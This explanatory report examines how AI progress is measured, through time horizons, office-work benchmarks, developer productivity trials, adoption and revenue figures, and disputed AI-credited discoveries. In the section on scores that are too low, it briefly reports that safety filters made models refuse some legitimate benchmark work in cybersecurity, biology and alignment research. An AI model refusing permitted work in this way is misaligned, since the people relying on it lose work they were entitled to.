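METR's time horizon is an attempt to express ability in a unit that means something outside a benchmark. Researchers first time skilled people on each task, then fit a curve to the model's successes and failures. In its simplest form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

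1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

where *h* is the time horizon and *b* determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%. Suppose *h* is one hour and *b* is 1. The model then succeeds on a third of two-hour tasks and a fifth of four-hour tasks. It reaches 80% only on tasks of 15 minutes or less, so a horizon of one hour does not mean that someone can safely hand it an hour's work.

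Kwa and colleagues found in 2025 that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR estimated the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, though it later slightly reduced its estimates for recent models. By May 2026 it had estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but it considers measurements in that range unreliable because its task set has too few tasks that long.

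The curve is based on the assumption that longer tasks are harder for models. The Center for AI Safety checked this assumption on the Remote Labor Index, using the hours the freelancers had reported. Success did not fall as the hours increased, and if anything rose slightly. The models could not do some work that a professional finishes quickly, such as transcribing music or trying out a real-time game. In minutes, they could finish other work that would take a person hours, including some digital art and programming.

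Both results can be right. METR's tasks are mostly software and research, so a longer task usually has more steps of a similar kind and more chances to fail. The freelance projects range from sound editing to architecture, and the differences between kinds of work may hide the effect of length. The data for fitting a curve are also limited, because GPT-5.5 succeeded on only about 15 projects and Opus 4.8 on about 20. The hours are self-reported, though Brand and Burnham point out that they correlate well with what clients paid.

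A time horizon of four hours on software tasks does not mean that a model can do half of all four-hour jobs. But scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen, and METR found that models improved about as fast on messy tasks as on tidy ones. Both results suggest that progress is not limited to tidy software problems.

### Other tests of office work

Since 2025, several organisations have built benchmarks for desk work. The high scores in the table come from different models and dates, so they show how much scores differ between benchmarks but can't be used to rank the models.

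| Benchmark | Where the tasks come from | What the agent receives | What counts as success | High score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Experts in 44 occupations | Instructions and the files it needs | An expert prefers the AI's work or calls it a tie | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) |
| APEX-Agents | Bankers, consultants and lawyers | Instructions and many irrelevant files | An AI grader confirms the facts on a checklist | 30% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
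| Remote Labor Index | Past freelance projects | The client's brief and the files it needs | A client would accept the work as equal to a professional's | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |
| GDPx | Specialist companies in 11 fields | A simulated workplace, sometimes with thousands of files | The agent completes the task, averaged over three attempts | 12% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| AA-Briefcase | Projects modelled on several weeks of office work | Thousands of emails, chat messages, transcripts and data files | The work meets every criterion | 3% (Claude Fable 5) |

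OpenAI designed GDPval to cover a large part of the economy. *GDPval*, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, uses tasks that experienced professionals in the nine sectors contributing most to US GDP wrote based on their own work. One task is to prepare a price quotation for medical equipment, and another is to answer an email about a pension plan. The tasks take people about seven hours on average. Epoch AI describes the grading as blind, because the expert sees two deliverables without being told which one the model produced.

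In February 2026 the best score on APEX-Agents was 30%, compared with 74% on GDPval, although APEX-Agents tasks take a person only about two hours. Brand and Burnham describe one task in which the agent has to decide whether leaked data counts as personal data under European law. The agent has no internet access and is given a folder that contains the relevant documents, but also papers for an unrelated client and privacy laws from other parts of the world. The benchmark's makers also used language models to make the tasks harder, and it is unclear how much less the tasks resemble ordinary work as a result.

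AA-Briefcase goes further by scattering the information across a whole project. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that weaker models overlooked relevant files or produced unusable results. Stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that required combining several sources. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met half of the criteria.

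*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI. It argues that a benchmark should not imitate the whole economy, because the first large revenues from AI will come from fields where the best models quickly pay for themselves. The benchmark therefore includes chip design, biology, finance and law, and leaves out government, real estate and insurance. In a finance task that Under30CEO describes, a fund buys about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the agent has to find the facts in roughly 2,000 files.

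Every model tested on GDPx scored zero in law, and only Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*. SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* lists 206 tasks, or about 19 per field. A model that fails all 19 could still have a true success rate of up to about 15%, so one model's zero would be weak evidence, though zeros from every model are stronger evidence. The 14 companies that supplied the tasks sell training data to AI developers, so they have a commercial interest in tasks that current models fail. The results are also changing quickly. On 26 November 2026, three weeks after the launch, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the lead, although it was poor at software engineering.

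### Why the scores differ so much

A benchmark's mix of tasks has a large effect on the score. If a model succeeds on 80% of written documents and 5% of multimedia projects, a benchmark with nine documents for every multimedia project would give it 72.5%, and one with the opposite mix would give it 12.5%. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing. The Remote Labor Index contains mostly visual and audio work, partly because evaluators must be able to inspect every deliverable in a web browser. A law firm using GPT-5.5 could therefore get results close to the model's GDPval score and far from its Remote Labor Index score, while an animation studio could find the reverse.

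The second cause is that the test builders have already done some of the work. GDPval gives the model what it needs, apart from some things it may have to look up on the web, much as Winograd gave SHRDLU a complete list of blocks. In an office, an employee first has to work out, for example, which of several versions of a contract is current. APEX-Agents and AA-Briefcase include some of this searching. Brand and Burnham observe that APEX-Agents, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index all leave out conversation, since the agent receives one set of instructions and hands in one result. Mazeika and colleagues excluded tutoring, project management and other work that depends on clients or coworkers, so even a score of 100% would not show that an agent could do those jobs.

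How well a benchmark score predicts real results also depends on the scoring rule. Suppose a task has 20 criteria and a model has an 84% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. It would meet 84% of the criteria on average, but it would meet all 20 on only about 3% of tasks. Which figure is the better guide depends on who uses the work. A manager who reads a draft closely can correct three omissions in a few minutes, but a client who receives the final version may find even one unacceptable.

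GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both compare a model's work with a professional's, so their results also depend on how good the professional was. Experts grading GDPval may prefer the better of two mediocre reports, and a tie counts in the model's favour. Evaluators on the Remote Labor Index use the professional's work as the reference, so they know which deliverable is the model's, and they decide whether a client would accept it.

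Some scores also become harder to interpret over time. Over half of the GDPval tasks involve research on the live web, and Brand and Burnham found that about 5% assume a date that has now passed. One task is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model can now look up what happened. Differences between models also shrink at the top of the scale. Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval, in which an AI judge compares pairs of models. In its *All evaluations*, the models in 10th to 15th place are only 23 rating points apart, which on the usual scale means that the 10th would win about 53% of comparisons with the 15th.

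Brand and Burnham expect progress on these benchmarks to come with real usefulness, but mainly for delegating separate tasks. If models saturated a benchmark, they would expect workers to spend less time producing documents and more time planning, delegating and checking. That is reasonable for GDPval in particular, because a high score means that a model can often produce the document once someone has defined the task and gathered the materials.

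### Scores that are too low

Benchmarks can also understate what a model would do in practice if they give it faulty or unfamiliar tools. On the original Remote Labor Index, GPT-5 completed 1.7% of the projects when it worked through typed commands and 0.8% when it operated a screen and mouse. That is four projects against two, so chance could explain the difference, but the tools had clear defects. Brand and Burnham note that Photoshop and some other standard programs did not run on the Linux test computers. Agents that worked through typed commands relied on a separate video generator, so its faults, such as garbled lettering, appeared in their work. On APEX-Agents, the model has to manage 79 special tools, many of which only repackage software that it probably already knows how to use.

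A test with a single attempt leaves out the revision that normally follows review. The maintainers in METR's study commented on the patches, but the agents never received the comments. In a working project, a programmer could pass on a comment about style and get a revised patch a few minutes later. Maintainers might accept a much larger share of patches after one round of comments, but METR did not measure this. The time spent on such rounds also has to be counted, because AI tools slowed experienced developers down in METR's earlier trial.

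Safety filters also lower some scores. Tamindir reports that filters in Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra blocked some of the GDPx work on cybersecurity, biology and alignment (making AI systems behave as intended). Without those three fields, GPT-6 Astra moves from third place to first. SemiAnalysis attributes Gemini 4 Carbon's lead in biology to looser filters. The lower score is the relevant one for a laboratory that can buy only the filtered product, but it underestimates what the same model could do for its developer or for a customer allowed to use it without the filters.

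## What happens to output when people use AI at work?

Benchmarks measure work that an AI does by itself, but most employers give AI tools to people. The effect on output therefore also depends on which tasks people use the tools for, how long they spend checking the results, and what happens to the work afterwards. The best evidence comes from software development, because developers leave detailed records of their work.

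### A slowdown that developers did not notice

METR ran its first randomised trial of AI tools between February and June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects averaging 1.1 million lines of code. The developers had worked on these projects for an average of five years.

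Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI for the task. When AI was allowed, developers could choose any tool, and most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks took about two hours on average, and the developers recorded their own time, including time spent on corrections after a colleague's review.

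Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts predicted even larger savings, with economists forecasting 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

The researchers measured time on tasks defined in advance because AI can inflate other measures of output. In this trial, developers wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour when they could use AI, so a study that counted lines might have reported a large gain.

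Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent more of it instructing the AI, waiting for it and checking its work, and slightly more of it idle. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five: the developers were too optimistic about AI, they knew their code very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. The slowdown was larger on tasks that developers knew well, so the researchers cautioned that AI might save a lot of time on new projects or unfamiliar code.

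### Why the second trial is hard to read

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
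| Second trial, new developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both intervals in the second trial include zero, so neither result alone rules out that AI made no difference. METR also regards the data as unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had withheld tasks they did not want to risk doing without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

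Suppose AI saves 5% of the time on half of a developer's tasks and 50% on the other half, and all the tasks would take equally long without it. The true average saving is 27.5%. If the developer submits only the first half to the trial, the trial will measure a saving of 5%, however carefully the researchers assign the tasks. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to give up AI. It was also hard to measure how long tasks took, because some developers worked on something else while an agent was running.

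METR thinks the true time saving was probably larger than it measured, but cannot say by how much. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) used the published data to estimate that AI reduced task time by 6% overall, and by 12% on tasks where developers had expected to save at least an hour. The estimate rose to about 20% when TFD assumed that half of all tasks were missing and resembled the most favourable ones in the data. TFD chose this assumption to favour AI, but AI may have saved even more time on the missing tasks than it implies.

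In May 2026, METR published a survey of 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but estimated that their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. Speed can increase more than value because people use AI for extra tasks that are quick but unimportant. For example, a researcher might build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a week, even though the project hardly needed one.

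These answers may also be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated. There is reasonable evidence of a speedup by 2026, but METR's trials do not establish its size.

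### A company that doubled its output of code

A company can avoid the problem of withheld tasks by recording everyone's work before and after they start using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a medium-sized software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output within a year. The measure was merged pull requests (proposed code changes added to the main version) per engineer.

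The study used records for 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number of pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Little changed when the company announced the target. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they began using AI and kept rising over the following months.

Some of the doubling may have had other causes, so He and colleagues compared each developer's change with that of coworkers over the same months. Their main estimate is that AI increased output by 46%. But developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and more productive developers may simply have used it more. Two other statistical methods gave average increases of only about 14% and 18%, and the 18% increase was not statistically significant. The company had also paid for unlimited use of the tools, so the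 researchers regard their results as an upper bound on what a typical company could expect.

The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the number of new features and bug fixes also rose, so developers probably did not meet the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. The study did not measure how useful the additional code was to customers.

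The gain was 44% in projects started since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, and the smaller figure could be due to chance. This fits METR's first trial, where developers working on old, familiar code got no benefit. The newer projects also used more modern technology, so age may not be the only reason for the difference.

Human review of code did not keep up with output. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. The company did not reverse changes more often, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. However, reversals are a poor measure of faults that take months to appear, or of code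 that becomes harder to maintain.

### The slowest step

Suppose a team can write 10 changes a week, review 12 and test 15 for release. It finishes 10, because writing is the slowest step.

| Situation | Written | Can review | Can test | Finished per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 12 | 15 | 10 |
| AI doubles writing | 20 | 12 | 15 | 12 |
| AI multiplies writing by ten | 100 | 12 | 15 | 12 |
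| Writing and review both double | 20 | 24 | 15 | 15 |

Doubling the speed of writing raises finished work by only 20%, and the review queue grows by eight changes every week. Writing even faster would only lengthen the queue. The team could instead review less thoroughly or let software do some of the reviewing, as He and colleagues' company did.

The same limit applies to one person who does every step. If AI makes a fraction *f* of the work *s* times as fast, the person's total output rises by a factor of

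1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f* / *s*)

If a developer spends 40% of their time writing code, doubling their writing speed raises output by 25%, since 1 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 1.25. Even if writing code took no time, output would rise by only 67%. These limits apply only while the rest of the work stays the same. Over time, the developer can move hours from writing to the other steps or find ways to speed those up too.

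### From lines of code to released software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) looked for this pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They compared developers who began using an AI tool with similar developers from the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year might be using AI privately. The figures below are for 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, while an interactive agent writes and edits code alongside the developer.

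| Measure of output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | All tools combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | About 17 times as many |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +109% | +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | +30% |

The last column also includes agents that work on their own until they finish a task, except in the row for releases, because they cannot publish one. Each figure in the column adds up separate estimates, so the 180% for commits combines 36% from people who adopted autocomplete in 2022 with 109% and 34% from people who later adopted the two kinds of agent.

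People may adopt a new tool just as they start a busy period, which would make the tool look more effective than it is. To check, the researchers studied two products without AI. Developers who bought a GitHub subscription showed no lasting increase in commits, and those who started using Docker, a tool for packaging software, showed an increase of about 23%. Busy periods are therefore unlikely to explain all of the 109% rise with interactive agents. At the other stages, the two products also had much smaller effects than the AI tools.

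Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If the previous stage's output grows by a factor *x* and human effort stays the same, a standard formula with the values they estimated gives the growth of the next stage as

(0.75 × *x*⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Doubling the earlier stage's output multiplies the next stage's output by 1.43. This factor can never exceed 1.59, however large *x* becomes. For autocomplete, *x* starts at 3.28 because lines of code rose by 228%. Applying the formula to five stages in turn gives gains of 54% in the number of files changed, 30% in commits, 19% in pull requests, 13% in projects and 9% in releases, which are close to the measured figures.

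The researchers chose the two values in the formula to match the autocomplete results, so the close fit is not independent evidence. With the same values, the formula underestimates the gains from interactive agents at the middle stages. Demirer and colleagues think this is because agents also help with later steps, such as preparing pull requests. If so, the gap between code written and software released could narrow as agents take over more of the process.

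Releases are useful only if people want them. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But each month's new apps received no more ratings in total in their first three months than earlier groups had, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Downloads of new Android apps were also roughly flat, and downloads of new Chrome extensions continued a decline that began before coding agents appeared.

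The extra apps may be poor, or good apps may be taking longer to find users, and the data cannot show which explanation is right. The data also leave out software that companies write for themselves. An accountant who uses AI to write a program for one office may save hours every week without adding anything to these figures.

### Customer support

A resolved customer support case is much closer to a final result than a line of code is. *Generative AI at Work* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support agents at a software company that was introducing an AI assistant. The assistant suggested replies during text chats, and the agents could use, edit or ignore them. Agents got access at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had the assistant with those still waiting for it.

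The assistant increased the number of cases resolved per hour by about 15%. Less experienced and less skilled agents gained about 30%, while the most experienced gained little speed and their quality fell slightly. With the assistant, new agents reached in two months a level that took others more than six. The company did not assign access at random, but the study measured thousands of people doing their ordinary jobs, which makes it stronger evidence than a short laboratory exercise.

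Even here, the department as a whole might not produce 15% more, because it cannot resolve more problems than customers report. The company can shorten waiting times or employ fewer agents instead. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* cites studies that found a similar gain for support staff, and gains of 26% for software developers and 50% for marketing. It describes the evidence for economy-wide effects as early and mixed.

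### Adoption and earnings

Estimates of how many companies use AI depend heavily on which companies a survey covers. Stanford HAI reports that 88% of surveyed organisations used AI in 2025. In the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, the share rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok in August 2026. The Census survey includes many small firms, and it counts a bakery with five employees as much as a bank. Neither figure measures how much a firm uses AI.

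*The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating earnings stayed at 37%. Most projects may not have been paying off yet, or the gains may have been too small or too recent to show up in company accounts. Managers also have to estimate the effect, and METR's first trial showed how wrong people can be about the benefits of AI, even in their own work.

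AI developers' revenue is firmer evidence of demand, because customers have to pay. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News. The Business Times reported a figure above $40 billion in August 2026. Reuters, citing one source, reported more than $65 billion for Anthropic at the end of July. These figures are recent revenue scaled up to a full year, not what the companies earned over twelve months.

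Revenue shows that many customers expect AI to be worth its price, but it doesn't measure how much more they produce. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Anthropic's Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times. Spending per pull request therefore rose about twelvefold, to about $19 in April. That is still little compared with an engineer's pay, so the spending may well have been worthwhile.

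Revenue can also understate the benefit, because many people use free versions. Stanford HAI estimates that, as of early 2026, US consumers get $172 billion a year in value from generative AI beyond what they pay. Such estimates depend on what people say the tools are worth to them. In METR's survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month, but METR considers this weak evidence because the answers varied widely.

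The AI laboratories also publish figures for their own work. Anthropic, whose main product is software, reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. That share does not measure the increase in output. At He and colleagues' company, AI wrote about 90% of pull requests by April 2026, but the main estimate of the gain was only 46%.

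### Does investment feed on itself?

Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark argued in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that once AI leaves the laboratory and becomes economically valuable, even small improvements are worth large sums if enough people use the product. This leads companies to invest more in research, which brings further improvements and attracts more investment.

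If a company earns $50 billion a year from advertising, a program that raised that revenue by 0.2% would bring in another $100 million, enough to pay for several hundred researchers. Making a block-stacking program 0.2% better would have earned nothing, so its developers depended on grants from people who believed in the research.

Spending since 2015 broadly fits the argument. Worldwide corporate investment in AI rose about 23-fold, from $25 billion in 2015 to $582 billion in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. But about $214 billion of the 2025 total went on mergers and acquisitions, where much of the money goes to a company's previous owners rather than to research.

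The growth was also uneven. Investment fell by 44% between 2021 and 2023, from $361 billion to $201 billion, although ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out during that period. It then more than doubled in 2025. These totals depend on interest rates and investors' expectations as well as technical progress, so a rise or fall in investment does not prove that research has sped up or stalled.

Companies can also invest too much in a technology that works. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $725 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, up from $410 billion the year before, according to Tom's Hardware. If these assets last five years on average, the 2026 spending works out to $145 billion a year, before electricity and staff. OpenAI and Anthropic have reported revenues of about $105 billion a year combined. The comparison is rough, because the four companies have many other customers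 and use some of the equipment for their own search engines, shops and advertisements. Still, it suggests that the spending will pay off only if revenue from AI keeps growing quickly, as it has so far.

The cycle that Russell, Dewey and Tegmark described can stop if customers find that the tools do not raise their earnings, or if each improvement costs more than it brings in. Something similar happened with expert systems. XCON's success encouraged other companies to buy them, but many of those companies later abandoned theirs. A fall in investment would not necessarily undo the technical progress. US telephone companies laid far more fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s than they could sell, and several went bankrupt, but the cables later carried internet traffic. AI chips would stay useful for less time, because newer chips can make them uneconomic within a few years.

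## How far should a real-world result change an estimate of progress?

Revenue and investment are only indirect evidence of what AI can do. A report that an AI system has done a real job is more direct, but its weight depends on how easily the same report could have appeared if the system were much less capable. The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. It is the probability of an observation if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. To use it, one writes the earlier belief as odds and multiplies:

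new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25.

### A worked example

Suppose that before seeing any results, an observer gives a 20% chance to the claim that a system can do a certain job reliably in ordinary use. The percentages in this example are illustrative.

The system then passes a toy version of the job. A system that could do the real job would pass 95% of the time, but one that could not would still pass 60% of the time, because the toy leaves out most of what makes the job hard. The likelihood ratio is 95/60, or about 1.6. The odds rise from 0.25 to 0.40, a probability of 28%.

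Now suppose that, instead of running the toy test, the developers announce in advance that the system will attempt the job once in a real workplace, and it succeeds. A capable system would succeed 80% of the time, with workplace accidents causing some failures, and an incapable one 10%. The ratio is 8, so the odds that the system is capable rise to 2 to 1, or a probability of 67%.

The same success is much weaker evidence of capability if the developers made ten independent attempts and published only the best. An incapable system has a 90% chance of failing each attempt, so its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. A capable system is almost certain to succeed at least once. The likelihood ratio therefore falls to about 1.5, and the probability that the system is capable rises only to 28%, no more than after the toy test.

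| Observation | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy success | 95% | 60% | 1.6 | 28% |
| Toy failure | 5% | 40% | 0.13 | 3% |
| Field success, announced in advance | 80% | 10% | 8 | 67% |
| Field failure, announced in advance | 20% | 90% | 0.22 | 5% |
| Field success, best of ten attempts | Almost 100% | 65% | 1.5 | 28% |

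Failing the toy test is much stronger evidence than passing it, because many incapable systems pass but a capable one almost never fails. A failure divides the odds that the system is capable by 8. This holds only if the toy task is an easier part of the real job. A language model may miscount the letters in a word and still write good programs, because programming rarely requires counting letters.

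Toy successes are seldom independent, since a program that passes one tidy test because every fact it needs is in its memory will pass the next one for the same reason. If they were independent, five of them would raise the estimate to 71%, slightly higher than the announced field success would.

The new estimate also depends on the earlier one. After the same announced field success, an observer who had given the system a 5% chance of working should move to 30%, and one who had given it a 50% chance should move to 89%. Two people can therefore agree about the strength of a result and still disagree about whether the system works.

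### What weakens a field result

Selective publication is the biggest problem in the example, and publishing every attempt would fix it. If the developers reported all ten and five had succeeded, the estimate would rise to 82%. If only four had succeeded, it would fall to 11%. Selection can also happen within a single project. Infobae's *Anthropic entra a la medicina* (2026) describes Anthropic's purchase of Mithril Medicine, a one-person biotechnology company whose founder used Claude to coordinate 11 outside laboratories. Claude condensed a 341-page production report in less than eight minutes, but this happened in a week that the team picked as an example, which may have been better than a typical one. To its credit, the team also examined six of Claude's errors, at least three of which reached outside laboratories in emails that people had edited and sent.

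Undisclosed human help raises the chance that an incapable system will appear to succeed. If help raised that chance from 10% to 40% in the example, and left a capable system's chance at 80%, the likelihood ratio would fall from 8 to 2 and the new estimate from 67% to 33%. Help can also be hard to define. A person may choose a promising question, clean the data, restart a stalled run or throw away bad answers without feeling that they did any of the work.

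A result without a fair comparison group may have a cause other than the one claimed. Mithril reported that seven mice treated with one of its antibodies had almost twice the grip strength of four untreated mice. But the researchers assigned the treatment by litter instead of at random, and they tested the treated mice 126 to 161 days after the others. The whole colony was moved in between. The litters or the housing could account for some of the difference. Anthropic also says Mithril reached this stage in under 18 months. Without a similar company that did not use Claude, nobody can tell how much of that speed was due to Claude.

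Many reports of real-world results come from people who benefit if the result looks good. Kapoor and colleagues note that often only the experimenters report on open-world evaluations, with little independent checking. An interested party can still be right, and its unfavourable results are unusually credible. Anthropic, for example, had no commercial reason to invent the losses of its office shop.

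Finally, the setting may change before anyone can repeat the work, sometimes because of the work itself. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about their app-store experiment four weeks before making it public, so that the company could prepare for a flood of apps submitted by agents. If Apple tightens its checks, a later agent that is no worse than theirs could fail where theirs succeeded.

### The enzyme discovery credited to Claude

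On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced a discovery made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists first noticed as an odd repeating pattern in DNA and later adapted for editing genes.

According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents spent 21 hours searching a huge database for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and picked out 3,500, which they narrowed down to 20. One agent noticed a repeating pattern beside the gene for an unusual enzyme and filed a report for human review. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe the pattern as a row of units, each about 200 letters of DNA long, with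 a partner gene, in very large viruses that infect bacteria. They argue that ordinary search programs miss anything odd because they sort sequences by features chosen in advance. They write that the records of the agents' work show Claude found the enzyme family by reading the DNA directly.

A few days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same systems for four years. They had not published their findings but had shared drafts and analyses with Claude. The New York Times reviewed messages and figures that seem to show Claude was extensively involved in his research, according to its article *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), reprinted in The Irish Times. Another scientist in the field said that many colleagues knew about these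 systems. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication, that Claude had not trained on users' conversations, and that its biologists could not see those conversations.

Mestre does not claim to have proof. He told CNN, in an interview carried by Scripps News, that he thought it more likely that experts had heavily guided the search than that his work had leaked. In mid-October he added, according to Sabah's *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026), that the task was narrow and that experts had prepared the data. Anthropic's own account supports part of this. Its scientists chose the enzyme family and gave the agents five examples, though The Irish Times notes that they did not describe the exact prompts. The biochemist Ilya Finkelstein pointed out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists and specialists in the field.

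The claims in dispute deserve different degrees of belief. The agents probably did pick out an unusual pattern in a mass of data, since the announcement describes transcripts of them doing so and Mestre agrees that the pattern exists. It is much less certain that they did so without help from earlier human work. The same report would have appeared if Claude had somehow learned from Mestre's drafts or if the prompts had pointed it in the right direction. The claim that the enzymes could edit genes has almost no support yet. Anthropic has not determined what they do, and Mestre says in elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas* that they do not resemble CRISPR at all.

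Anthropic could strengthen its case by releasing the prompts and complete records. A better test would copy the protein-folding contest CASP. Several laboratories would each hold back a finding that nobody had typed into an AI service, and independent judges would count how many the agents found.

The intermediate numbers are clearer for a later project. In November 2026, Anthropic's researchers used Claude to search for bacterial relatives of vaults, barrel-shaped protein structures in animal cells whose function is unknown. Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026) reports that 15 of the candidates they tested yielded protein pure enough to study, and seven of those assembled into vault-like particles. Leonard Rome, who discovered vaults and advised the project, found the result exciting but said it was hard to divide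 the credit between Claude and the company's enormous resources. Another biologist thought the laboratory confirmation was the real advance, because earlier work had already pointed to such proteins in bacteria. The result was still a preprint and had not been reviewed by independent experts.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Mathematics removes some of these doubts, because a proof is right or wrong whoever wrote it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). An unreleased model produced them. The month before, OpenAI claimed to have used the same model to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe moving fluids.

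Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The check confirms that the conclusion follows from the stated assumptions, and it is stronger evidence of this than a company's word or a tired referee's approval. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the title, that nobody had proved it before, and that it was worth proving. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the results without a formal proof could contain errors.

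The number 722 is not enough to calculate how often the model succeeds. Assuming every manuscript is sound, the model solved 72% of the problems if it attempted 1,000, but fewer than 1% if it attempted 100,000. The difficulty of the problems matters as much, and OpenAI learned in 2025 that a problem on a public list of open questions may already have a solution in an old paper. While the model is unreleased, other mathematicians can check its proofs but cannot test it on problems of their own.

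There is also a dispute about where the ideas came from, as with the enzymes. elDiarioAR mentions suspicions that the Navier–Stokes solution drew on the ideas of two Spanish mathematicians who were working on the problem, and The Irish Times reports that a leading mathematician had been using OpenAI's model to work towards a solution. Borrowed ideas would make a proof weaker evidence that the model can solve such problems alone, though they would not make the proof wrong.

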